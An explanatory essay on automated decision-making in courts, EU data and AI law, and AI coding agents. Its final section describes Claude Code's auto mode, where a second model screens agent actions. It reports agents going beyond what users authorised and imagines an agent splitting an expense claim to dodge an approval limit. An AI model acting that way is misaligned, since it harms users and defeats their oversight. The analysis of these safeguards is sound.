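Lord Pannick, a barrister who sits as an independent, asked whether the Lord Chief Justice should have to agree to the list of offences. The Lord Chief Justice or the head of the tribunals has to agree when the Lord Chancellor decides which civil cases go through the new online procedure, but no judge has to agree to the list of offences. Pannick's suggestion seems sensible, since a criminal conviction is usually more serious than a change in how someone files a civil claim. The Act as passed doesn't require this agreement.

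### A power without any offences

The procedure came into force on 7 November 2023. The government put the draft regulations before Parliament on 4 December and withdrew them on 23 January 2024. The record in UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023) includes no reason for the withdrawal. The government appears not to have replaced the regulations, and until Parliament approves new ones, prosecutors cannot offer automatic conviction for any offence.

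Around the same time, in early 2024, Northern Trains asked the Department for Transport whether it was lawful to prosecute certain fare offences through the single-magistrate procedure. It was not, and the Chief Magistrate quashed six convictions that August. Just over 59,000 more followed over the next months, according to the *Annex B timeline* published by the rail regulator, ORR. Nothing in these records links the unlawful prosecutions to the withdrawn regulations.

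It is relevant to automation all the same, because human magistrates decided those cases and still convicted tens of thousands of people through a procedure that did not cover their offence. A program would have rejected every one of these cases if it had the correct list of offences, but with the wrong list it would have made the same mistake just as often.

### Vos: first by agreement

Vos was Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, when he gave the speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* in Edinburgh in April 2026. He said economics would inevitably bring machines into "routine judicial decision-making" (Vos, 2026). He expected programs to decide many ordinary cases as reliably as judges, and far faster and more cheaply, but at first only when the parties agreed.

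His main example, taken from a report by the French group Le Club des Juristes, was damages for personal injury. He argued that once a machine has every relevant recent judgment, working out what an injured person should get is "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise".

This is plausible when both sides agree on the injury. If a cyclist has broken her wrist and recovered in three months, a program can find what courts have awarded for similar fractures. But suppose she is a violinist, and two doctors disagree about whether she will play professionally again. The award then depends mostly on which doctor is right, and past awards are little help in deciding that. It would therefore be a mistake to treat all injury damages as one case type.

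Vos also used the size of the claim as a test. In his February speech at the Old Bailey, *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), he argued that most people accept "a rougher and readier solution" for a dispute about £50 than for one about millions. He cited eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year. In *AI in Arbitration* (2026), he doubted that humans decide them. But a damages award can be worth millions and still be mechanical to calculate, so under his likeness test a machine would decide it, even though a money limit would leave it to a judge.

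He still wanted humans to make the final decisions about people's rights. The government may use AI to set someone's pension, he told the Edinburgh audience, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge it. He also doubted that a machine could be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. He said people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after Parliament has debated the matter carefully and changed the law. In June he added that this debate would have to settle whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

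Vos also saw the weakness of a compromise in which the machine recommends and the judge decides. In a lecture in Australia, reported in Legal Futures' *Vos*, he predicted that a judge faced with 1,000 machine recommendations would end up approving them under pressure of time and money. Dutch student grant officials had done much the same.

An appeal may not be much of a safeguard either. Vos (2026), in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, recalled that the irritable and perhaps unjust judge of earlier times probably faced no more appeals than better judges did, despite his erratic decisions. His point was that confidence in a court matters as much as the result. But if he is right about appeals, a low number of them against a machine would not show that its decisions were good.

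His expectations about consent are the hardest part of his position to defend. He wants people to choose a machine "with their eyes open", but he also predicts that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic". Few people who agree automatically will weigh what they are giving up.

### Briggs: a question for taxpayers

Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, thought that judges should not decide whether AI should replace them in some or even all civil cases. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a lecture given in Oxford in May, Briggs (2026) called this a "democratic question".

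Briggs expected a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims, because people without lawyers can now use a chatbot to turn a grievance into a passable claim within seconds. Court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. Ten years earlier the civil courts had made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but the pandemic wiped out the surplus and he doubted that taxpayers would want to fund a large increase. He argued that AI that summarises documents or checks a judge's grammar would help, but not nearly enough, which raises the question of whether AI should decide the cases.

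Briggs guessed that the average taxpayer might be happy for a robot to decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay. He thought people would still prefer a human if the case put any of these at risk:

- their liberty
- their home
- access to their children
- their solvency, if losing could mean ruin or bankruptcy

He said the threshold was hard to define and thought it "may well shift over time". He acknowledged that this was a guess, based on discussions he had about ten years earlier, when he reviewed the civil courts.

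The list is better than a money limit in one respect, because it is based on what a person could lose rather than the sum claimed. But a court often cannot tell at the start what a person could lose. If a tenant loses a small claim over a kettle and cannot pay, she may fall behind with the rent and face eviction. A human judge would then hear the eviction case, but the machine's decision on the kettle would already be final.

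Vos and Briggs also rely on different people's consent. Vos mostly means the two sides of a dispute, while Briggs means voters and taxpayers, most of whom are not in court and may never expect to be. Voters and taxpayers could reasonably limit how many judges the state pays for. But a majority could also save money by giving up a protection that other people need, so a vote does not remove the need for the individual's consent.

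Briggs also didn't explain how the public would give its answer. He did complain that when the courts went digital, working groups of judges and civil servants considered the aims "behind closed doors", while the rules followed in a hurry. In 2016 he had recommended a committee for online rules, but by May 2026 it had still not issued any. *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the first pilots under the committee's rules had started by the end of September, covering digital possession claims in three county courts. A possession claim usually seeks to evict someone from their home. The courts have started with a type of case on Briggs's list of matters for humans, though filing a claim online doesn't mean that a machine decides it.

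### How a queue produces consent

In an invented example, a shop owes a customer £1,000 and both sides could agree to let a machine decide her claim. A judge would find in her favour 95% of the time, but going to court would cost her an unrecoverable £150 in fees and lost time. The machine would be free and would find in her favour 85% of the time.

On average, court would leave her with 0.95 × £1,000 − £150 = £800, and the machine with £850. She does better to choose the machine, even though it wrongly rejects her claim three times as often as a judge would. If the government made the courts faster and her costs fell to £50, court would leave her with £900 and she would choose the judge, although the machine had not changed.

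A high acceptance rate may therefore mean only that the alternative is bad. A government could raise the rate by neglecting the courts, then cite it as proof that people trust machines. The customer still benefits from having the choice, since without the machine she would have £50 less. But the arrangement would be a bad one if the machine gave ministers a reason to let the courts get worse. To guard against this, the government could publish court waiting times and costs alongside the acceptance rate, and stop extending the machine's work if the courts fell below a set standard.

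By this measure, the passenger without a ticket has a freer choice than the customer. She can turn down automatic conviction and still have one magistrate decide her case on the papers, without a hearing. But it is hard for her to know which option is better.

The shop must also agree. If it gains from delay, it may refuse. If it expects machine decisions to favour businesses, it may add a clause to its terms of sale that sends every dispute to a machine. The customer would then have agreed before any dispute arose, probably without reading the clause. Vos thought it quite possible that AI arbitration clauses would become widespread. He had no objection in principle if "competent commercial parties" agree to them, but a customer ticking a box is in a different position.

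### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

Such consent is easiest to try in arbitration, where the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute and can choose the procedure. Vos pointed out that they could therefore choose a machine without waiting for Parliament.

According to Vos, the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 that it was offering an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes. The dispute must involve only two parties, be under a certain value, and be decided on documents alone, without live witnesses. The AI assesses the merits of each side's claims and drafts the award. A human arbitrator then tests the reasoning and reviews the decision.

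These limits are sensible. If a builder claims payment for extra work and the owner says she never ordered it, the answer may be in the contract and a few emails. Restricting the service to cases decided on documents excludes those where the arbitrator must decide which witness to believe. Construction firms also tend to know what arbitration is, so they can more easily give the informed consent that Vos asks for.

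Formally, the service is decision support. How much the human review adds depends on how long the arbitrator spends on each draft and how often they change the outcome. If changes are very rare, either the AI is good or the reviewers have stopped looking closely, as Vos expects of the judge with 1,000 recommendations. The association could find out which by mixing deliberately flawed drafts in with the real ones, as long as someone corrects them before they reach the parties.

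Vos thought that probably only caution kept arbitration from dropping the human reviewer, and that financial considerations would probably outweigh that caution in the end. He was more worried about what happens when an award is wrong. In England, the losing side could try to challenge the award for serious irregularity if it was obtained in a way contrary to public policy. That ground was not written with a machine's bad reasoning in mind, and Vos called such a challenge only "theoretically possible".

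### Testing Briggs's guess

Experiments on how people view machine judges partly support Briggs. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2022), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,822 people in all. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. They trusted the algorithm less in emotionally complex cases than in simple or technically complex ones.

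That fits Briggs's example of access to children but not a money limit, because an argument between former partners over cheap furniture can be more emotional than a large dispute between companies.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which people generally saw proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision people could understand. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it denied people a voice or treated them without dignity.

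If so, better machines could meet many people's objection, and the line may shift, as Briggs expects. But both studies used imagined cases and appeared before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about opinion in England in 2026. A better test would ask a representative sample to choose between a judge in nine months and a machine tomorrow, first for the kettle and then for an eviction, with the cost to taxpayers stated each time.

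Even a good survey would measure opinions that the technology may change. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), by the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, distinguishes "equitable justice", in which a judge uses moral discretion to fit the decision to the person, from "codified justice", which puts standard treatment first. AI suits codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. Re and Solow-Niederman argue that as courts use AI more, people come to value standard treatment more, which makes AI more attractive. They expected the effect to be greatest in areas such as criminal justice, where many people now consider discretion most important.

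Automatic conviction would be a small example. People who have only known a £66 fine for travelling without a ticket may come to find it unfair that a magistrate fines one passenger £40 and another £150. They might be right, since fixed penalties prevent favouritism. But if the public's answer to Briggs's democratic question depends partly on what the courts have already automated, the choice of which case types to automate first matters a great deal.

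### Judges and machines with the same case

Vos assumes that machines will decide routine cases as reliably as judges, and researchers have begun to compare the two. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

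The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make the model behave more like a human judge by changing its instructions.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, on which state's law applied to a claim, a question that 61 federal judges had already answered. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

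This supports Vos for types of case in which the rule is clear and the facts are settled. A creditor and debtor who disagree only about which interest rate the law prescribes would do better with something that applies the law correctly every time. But both experiments supplied the facts, so neither tested whether a model can tell which of two doctors is right about the violinist's wrist. Each experiment also used only one legal problem, so they cannot establish an error rate for small claims.

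They also bear on Briggs's view that humans are better at equity and mercy. The judges in the first experiment responded to how sympathetic the defendant was. Whether that was mercy or bias depends on whether the law allowed them to take sympathy into account. If it did not, the sympathetic defendant gained an advantage that an equally deserving but less likeable one would not have received. Where the law does allow it, as when a magistrate sets a fine, a machine that ignores the person's circumstances fails to do part of the magistrate's job.

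## European Union: exemptions for narrow tasks and for decisions with a person involved

Vos expected a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to end up approving them. Under two EU laws, much depends on whether a person in that position is really deciding. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems in sensitive areas such as welfare, but exempts some that do only limited work. An organisation that wants to avoid both can say that its staff decide and the software only helps them.

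### "Solely" automated

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has legal effects, and refusing a loan can be similarly significant. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, as German law does for automated tax assessments.
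- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health data.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having somebody sign at the end. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. These require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and say that person should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch student grant officials and Australia's aged care assessors would probably fail this test.

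### A credit score that counted as the decision

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

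The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges also worried that treating only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it since the decision was the bank's. They also read the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

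SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, so the judgment doesn't directly settle what happens when an official approves the output of the office's own software. But the court looked at what the lender did with the score. By the same reasoning, a decision signed by an official should still count as automated if the office refuses nearly everyone the software scores poorly. The office would then need a law that authorises full automation, because it could hardly rely on consent from people who need the money.

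The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong". The rate at which officials agree with the software can't settle this. As with the AI arbitrator's drafts, reviewers may rarely make changes either because the software is good or because they check its output carelessly.

A later ruling, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, strengthened the right to an explanation. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that a person in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. A rule that exempted decisions about small sums would have denied the customer this explanation.

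### Four ways to be exempt

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes judging whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, checking their creditworthiness and helping judges apply the law. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, and design it so that people can oversee it. A public body that uses the system must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Someone affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation.

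Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, the system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must meet one of four conditions, all of which depend on what the provider intends the system to do.

One exemption covers narrow procedural tasks. The law firm Freshfields gives two examples from the Commission's draft guidelines: turning unstructured data into structured data, and sorting documents into predefined classes. The Act's preamble adds finding duplicates among a large number of applications. These tasks are usually harmless, but a program that mistakes twins' applications for duplicates and removes one has in effect refused it.

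One exemption covers AI that improves the result of finished human work. The preamble's example is polishing the language of a document someone has already drafted. An official who has refused a benefit and written down her reasons can use AI to make the letter clearer. If she types only "refuse, income too high" and the system composes the reasons, it may supply grounds she never considered.

One exemption covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher has marked some pupils differently from her usual pattern. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The weakness of this condition is that it makes past decisions the standard. If an office has long been too harsh on self-employed applicants, the system will flag an official who starts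 treating them fairly.

**A preparatory task.** The preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions tools for handling files, including indexing and searching, and describes their possible impact on the later assessment as "very low". That is true when a search tool works, but if it misses a doctor's letter, the official assesses the case without evidence the applicant sent in. This condition is probably the easiest to stretch, because almost any software an official uses before deciding could be called preparatory.

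A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Providers also can't easily gain an exemption by splitting a large system into harmless pieces. Freshfields reports that, when AI agents work together, the draft guidelines exempt only parts that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

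Under the Act, programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people are not AI systems, so the averaging behind Robodebt would have needed no exemption. Article 22, by contrast, applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

### The provider marks its own work

The provider decides first whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before selling the system or putting it into use, show them to the national authorities on request, and register the system in a public EU database. The Act, as passed in 2024, required the database entry to name the condition the provider relied on and summarise its reasons.

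A national market surveillance authority can examine the system and overrule the provider's classification. The provider then has to meet the high-risk rules, and faces a fine if it misclassified the system to get around them or fails to comply in time. The Commission can add, change or delete conditions for the exemption.

This gives a provider in doubt a reason to claim the exemption. Suppose that full compliance would cost €200,000, and that the provider sees a 10% chance of an inspection that finds the system high-risk. If the authority accepts that the provider made an honest mistake and doesn't fine it, claiming the exemption costs 10% of €200,000, or €20,000 on average. If the provider expects a fine as well, the fine would have to reach €1.8 million before claiming the exemption cost as much as complying, since the fine and compliance would then total €2 million, and 10% of that is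 €200,000. This invented example ignores harm to the provider's reputation, but it shows why a rule that relies on self-assessment needs either frequent inspections or large fines.

An authority could instead approve each system before sale, but the record so far doesn't suggest that this would be quick. The Act gave the European Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May and were still a draft in late July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Approving products individually would probably take even longer.

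Registration is therefore an important safeguard, because it lets an authority or a journalist look for doubtful claims without already knowing that a product exists. But the duty covers only providers who accept that their system is on the list and then claim an exemption, so a provider who argues that its system is not on the list does not have to register it.

This gap also affects the courts. The list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The preamble states that this category should not extend to "purely ancillary administrative activities" that don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments and communication between staff. (It also states that a human must make the final decision, a question Vos and Briggs treated as open for England.) A provider of software that blacks out names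 can reasonably say that its product is outside the list. The same argument is weaker for software that decides which eviction hearings come first, since one tenant may lose her home while another's case is still waiting, and it fails for software that summarises the evidence for the judge.

### "Complete" or "needs attention"

Suppose a city buys an AI tool to sort applications for housing allowance. The tool reads each form and its attachments and labels the application "complete" or "needs attention". An official then decides every case, whatever the label.

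The provider has a good case for an exemption. The tool checks whether there is a lease, a payslip and a signature, which is a narrow procedural task much like sorting documents into predefined classes. The provider can also call the work preparatory, since an official still has to assess whether the applicant qualifies. Clerks have long done this sorting without being thought to decide who gets the allowance. If the tool finds a missing payslip on the first day, the applicant hears about it that day instead of a month later. Treating the tool as high-risk could make it too expensive for a small city, and applicants there would still wait a month to learn what was missing.

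The first argument against an exemption is that the label affects applicants. Applications labelled "complete" may take a week and the others six, and someone behind on rent may not be able to wait that long. Officials may also start to read "needs attention" as "suspicious". If the city rejects any application that stays incomplete for 14 days, an applicant whose label is wrong can lose the allowance without an official ever weighing the claim.

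How the provider built the tool matters even more. The provider might have trained it on old files to predict which applications officials would query. Such a tool could learn that people with irregular earnings or several recent addresses cause more work, and send them to the slow queue even when their documents are complete. It would then be using personal data to evaluate applicants, which is very likely profiling and would rule out any exemption.

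The exemption is defensible if the tool checks documents against a published list and a "needs attention" label leads only to a request for whatever is missing. It is not defensible if the tool predicts trouble from facts about the applicant or if the label affects the result, though both tools would look the same on an official's screen. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, warns firms to recheck systems they had treated as out of scope because those systems only rank, filter or prepare inputs for a human decision.

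The city could test whether the label influences its officials by hiding it in some cases. Suppose officials refuse 16% of 500 "needs attention" applications when they can see the label, and 10% of another 500, picked at random from the same group, when they can't. Seeing the label would then seem to cause about six extra refusals per hundred applications. That would undermine the claim that the tool does not materially influence decisions, and would also be evidence of reliance under SCHUFA.

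Whether a system qualifies for an exemption can change after it is sold. If the city decides next year that "complete" applications no longer need an official, the provider's assessment may be out of date even though nobody has changed the software. Under the AI Act, a user who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This is a sensible rule for boundary drift, but a city that relaxes its checks a little every few months may never notice when the rule starts to apply.

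### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU has adopted the part on the AI Act, but the part on the GDPR is still a proposal.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the readiness of standards and other support, but the final text set fixed delays instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

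Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards, guidance and national authorities. This is a fair reason, since a provider can't show that it meets a standard nobody has written. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the changes as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. But the delay lets a city spend 16 more months using a high-risk tool to judge benefit claims without the Act's safeguards. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply, so a tool bought before the new start date could remain outside the rules even longer.

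The Commission had also proposed dropping the duty to register exempt systems, which it considered a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have documented their reasons, but outsiders would not have known whom to ask. Negotiators restored registration in the deal of 7 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the deal for weakening key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity to simplify further. Keeping registration was the right choice because a provider that has already written its assessment can easily copy a summary into a database, and without the entry an authority would mostly have to wait for complaints from people who don't know the tool exists.

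The proposal for Article 22 would replace the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the three existing situations. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Suppose a bank has enough staff to read every loan application. On a strict reading of the present law, it doesn't need to automate the decision, so it can't use the contract exception. Under the proposal it could use it, and a rejected customer would have to ask for human intervention afterwards.

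In SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026), eleven business federations supported the rewrite. They argued that legal ambiguity threatens both compliance and innovation, and that a list of permitted cases fits how modern services work. They wanted to keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) to the Commission's plan to move away from a general ban. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

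The dispute over "right" and "allowed only" seems less important than either side suggests. The court in SCHUFA already read the right as a prohibition with exceptions, and the Commission's version has the same exceptions. The change to the contract exception would matter more, because it would remove a reason for keeping people involved in ordinary commercial decisions.

Governments seem to have chosen a different limit on automated decisions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the wording about a right, which critics had defended most loudly. But its preamble kept the clarification that a firm may automate a contract decision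 which a human could also take, and this would lead to more automated decisions.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne said the measures would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Talks can't start until Parliament has a position too, and by late October it had none and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, companies and academics was still asking legislators not to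 sacrifice people's rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The existing Article 22 still applies for now.

### Britain reverses the default

Article 22 in the EU bans significant decisions made with full automation, with some exceptions. The United Kingdom kept this rule when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have generally been free to make such decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

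The law still bans automated decisions that use sensitive data, with narrow exceptions. The ban would matter to the taxpayer who missed the filing deadline while in hospital, because her appeal contains information about her health. HMRC can send the £100 penalty by computer, but to let a computer reject her appeal, it would need either her explicit consent or both a legal basis for the automated decision and a substantial public interest. HMRC might argue that section 103 supplies the legal basis. Someone whose excuse was a broken computer would not have the same protection, though judging that excuse may take just as much discretion.

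The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which roughly puts into law what the European guidelines had recommended. Organisations must also consider how far a decision depends on profiling. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. They could decide that an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day is not meaningfully involved, or that she is. If they decided that she is, people whose cases she approved would lose the safeguards for automated decisions, even if she had never opened their files.

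## AI agents: which actions run without a person's approval

A programmer who works with an AI agent may approve hundreds of actions a day without reading them closely. The agent reads files, runs commands and sends data to other computers, and it would be little use if it stopped for permission every time. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which actions it may take without asking, which need a person's approval and which it may never take.

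Claude Code, a programming agent from the American AI company Anthropic, reads and searches files without asking. Under its original default setting, it asked before running a command or changing a file, and the user could approve the action once or tell the agent not to ask again. Users can also write rules that forbid an action, which override rules that allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software around the model enforces these rules, so a user's instructions to the model can affect what it tries to do but not what the software allows.

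### Four rule-makers for one expense claim

Suppose an employee asks her company's agent to claim €185 for a business trip (€140 for a hotel and €45 for dinner). Four parties have a say in what happens next.

| Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|
| The developer who built the agent | The agent reads receipts and fills in forms unasked, but needs approval to submit anything. |
| The company's administrator | The agent may submit claims of up to €200 unasked. It may never change the bank account that receives the money. |
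| The employee | The agent must show her any claim that includes a meal. |
| A second AI model | The model blocks a submission that goes beyond what she asked for. |

The claim is under €200, but it includes a dinner, so the employee sees it before it goes in.

Real products have similar layers. Anthropic lets people who build agents with its toolkit list the actions that run automatically and write their own check for everything else. In Claude Code, the settings an administrator makes for an organisation override the user's, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, except for a few security settings where a stricter setting at a lower level still applies. Under a similar arrangement, the employee could not raise the €200 limit herself.

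If the hotel had cost €310, the agent would have had to wait for approval, unless it submitted the bill as two claims of €155. A limit on the whole trip, rather than on each claim, prevents the agent from avoiding approval this way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes a payment protocol with an overall limit of this kind. The user signs a "mandate" that authorises the agent to spend money and limits how much she can lose.

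Neither limit shows whether she had dinner with a client or an old friend. The company may reasonably risk paying €45 for a private dinner because the loss is its own, but when a public authority wrongly refuses a €45 claim, the claimant loses the money.

### A model that approves another model's actions

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second model judges the actions instead, unless the user or administrator chooses otherwise. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

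According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system automatically approves actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions the user has allowed under a narrow rule. It also approves edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can review and undo them. Everything else goes to the second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, since those could persuade it to make a bad decision.

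The second model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks again with more careful reasoning. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full procedure wrongly blocked only 0.4%. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

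The model often has to judge whether the user authorised an action. Someone who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" may want it to delete old versions of the code on her own computer, but not the copies her colleagues use. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses staff examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

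Whether a vague request covers a drastic action is the same kind of question as whether an illness excuses a late tax return. The German tax filter sorts returns using cut-offs that officials set in advance. In auto mode, Anthropic and its customers write the criteria, but a second model interprets them for each action, so in effect that model decides which actions are routine.

Anthropic also overrides some permissions that users granted earlier. Auto mode suspends any permission that would let the agent run almost any program, because it would let the most dangerous commands bypass the second model. The permission applies again if the user switches to another mode.

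### Earned trust or approval fatigue

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given some commands standing permission to run, and this share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

This may be because users had learned that the agent was reliable, or because they were tired of clicking "approve", which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Both lead to the same settings, but only the first is a good reason to let more actions run without approval.

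Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports the more favourable explanation. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

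In Anthropic's interpretation, people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people watch carefully. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. They would probably interrupt more once they stopped approving every action, even if they watched no more closely. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

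Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and that the default setting pushed beginners towards manual approval. People who found the agent unreliable probably quit long before their 750th session, so those who remained may have trusted it more from the start.

The evidence for fatigue comes from the announcement of auto mode. Users approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Plans also give people more to disagree about.

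Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot explain why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early. They may not have recognised the danger, or may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

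The test gives little support for keeping both checks. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have let through, and 110 got past both the testers and auto mode. Requiring a person's approval in addition to the second model's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers would raise it further, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

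Results from real use are similar but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

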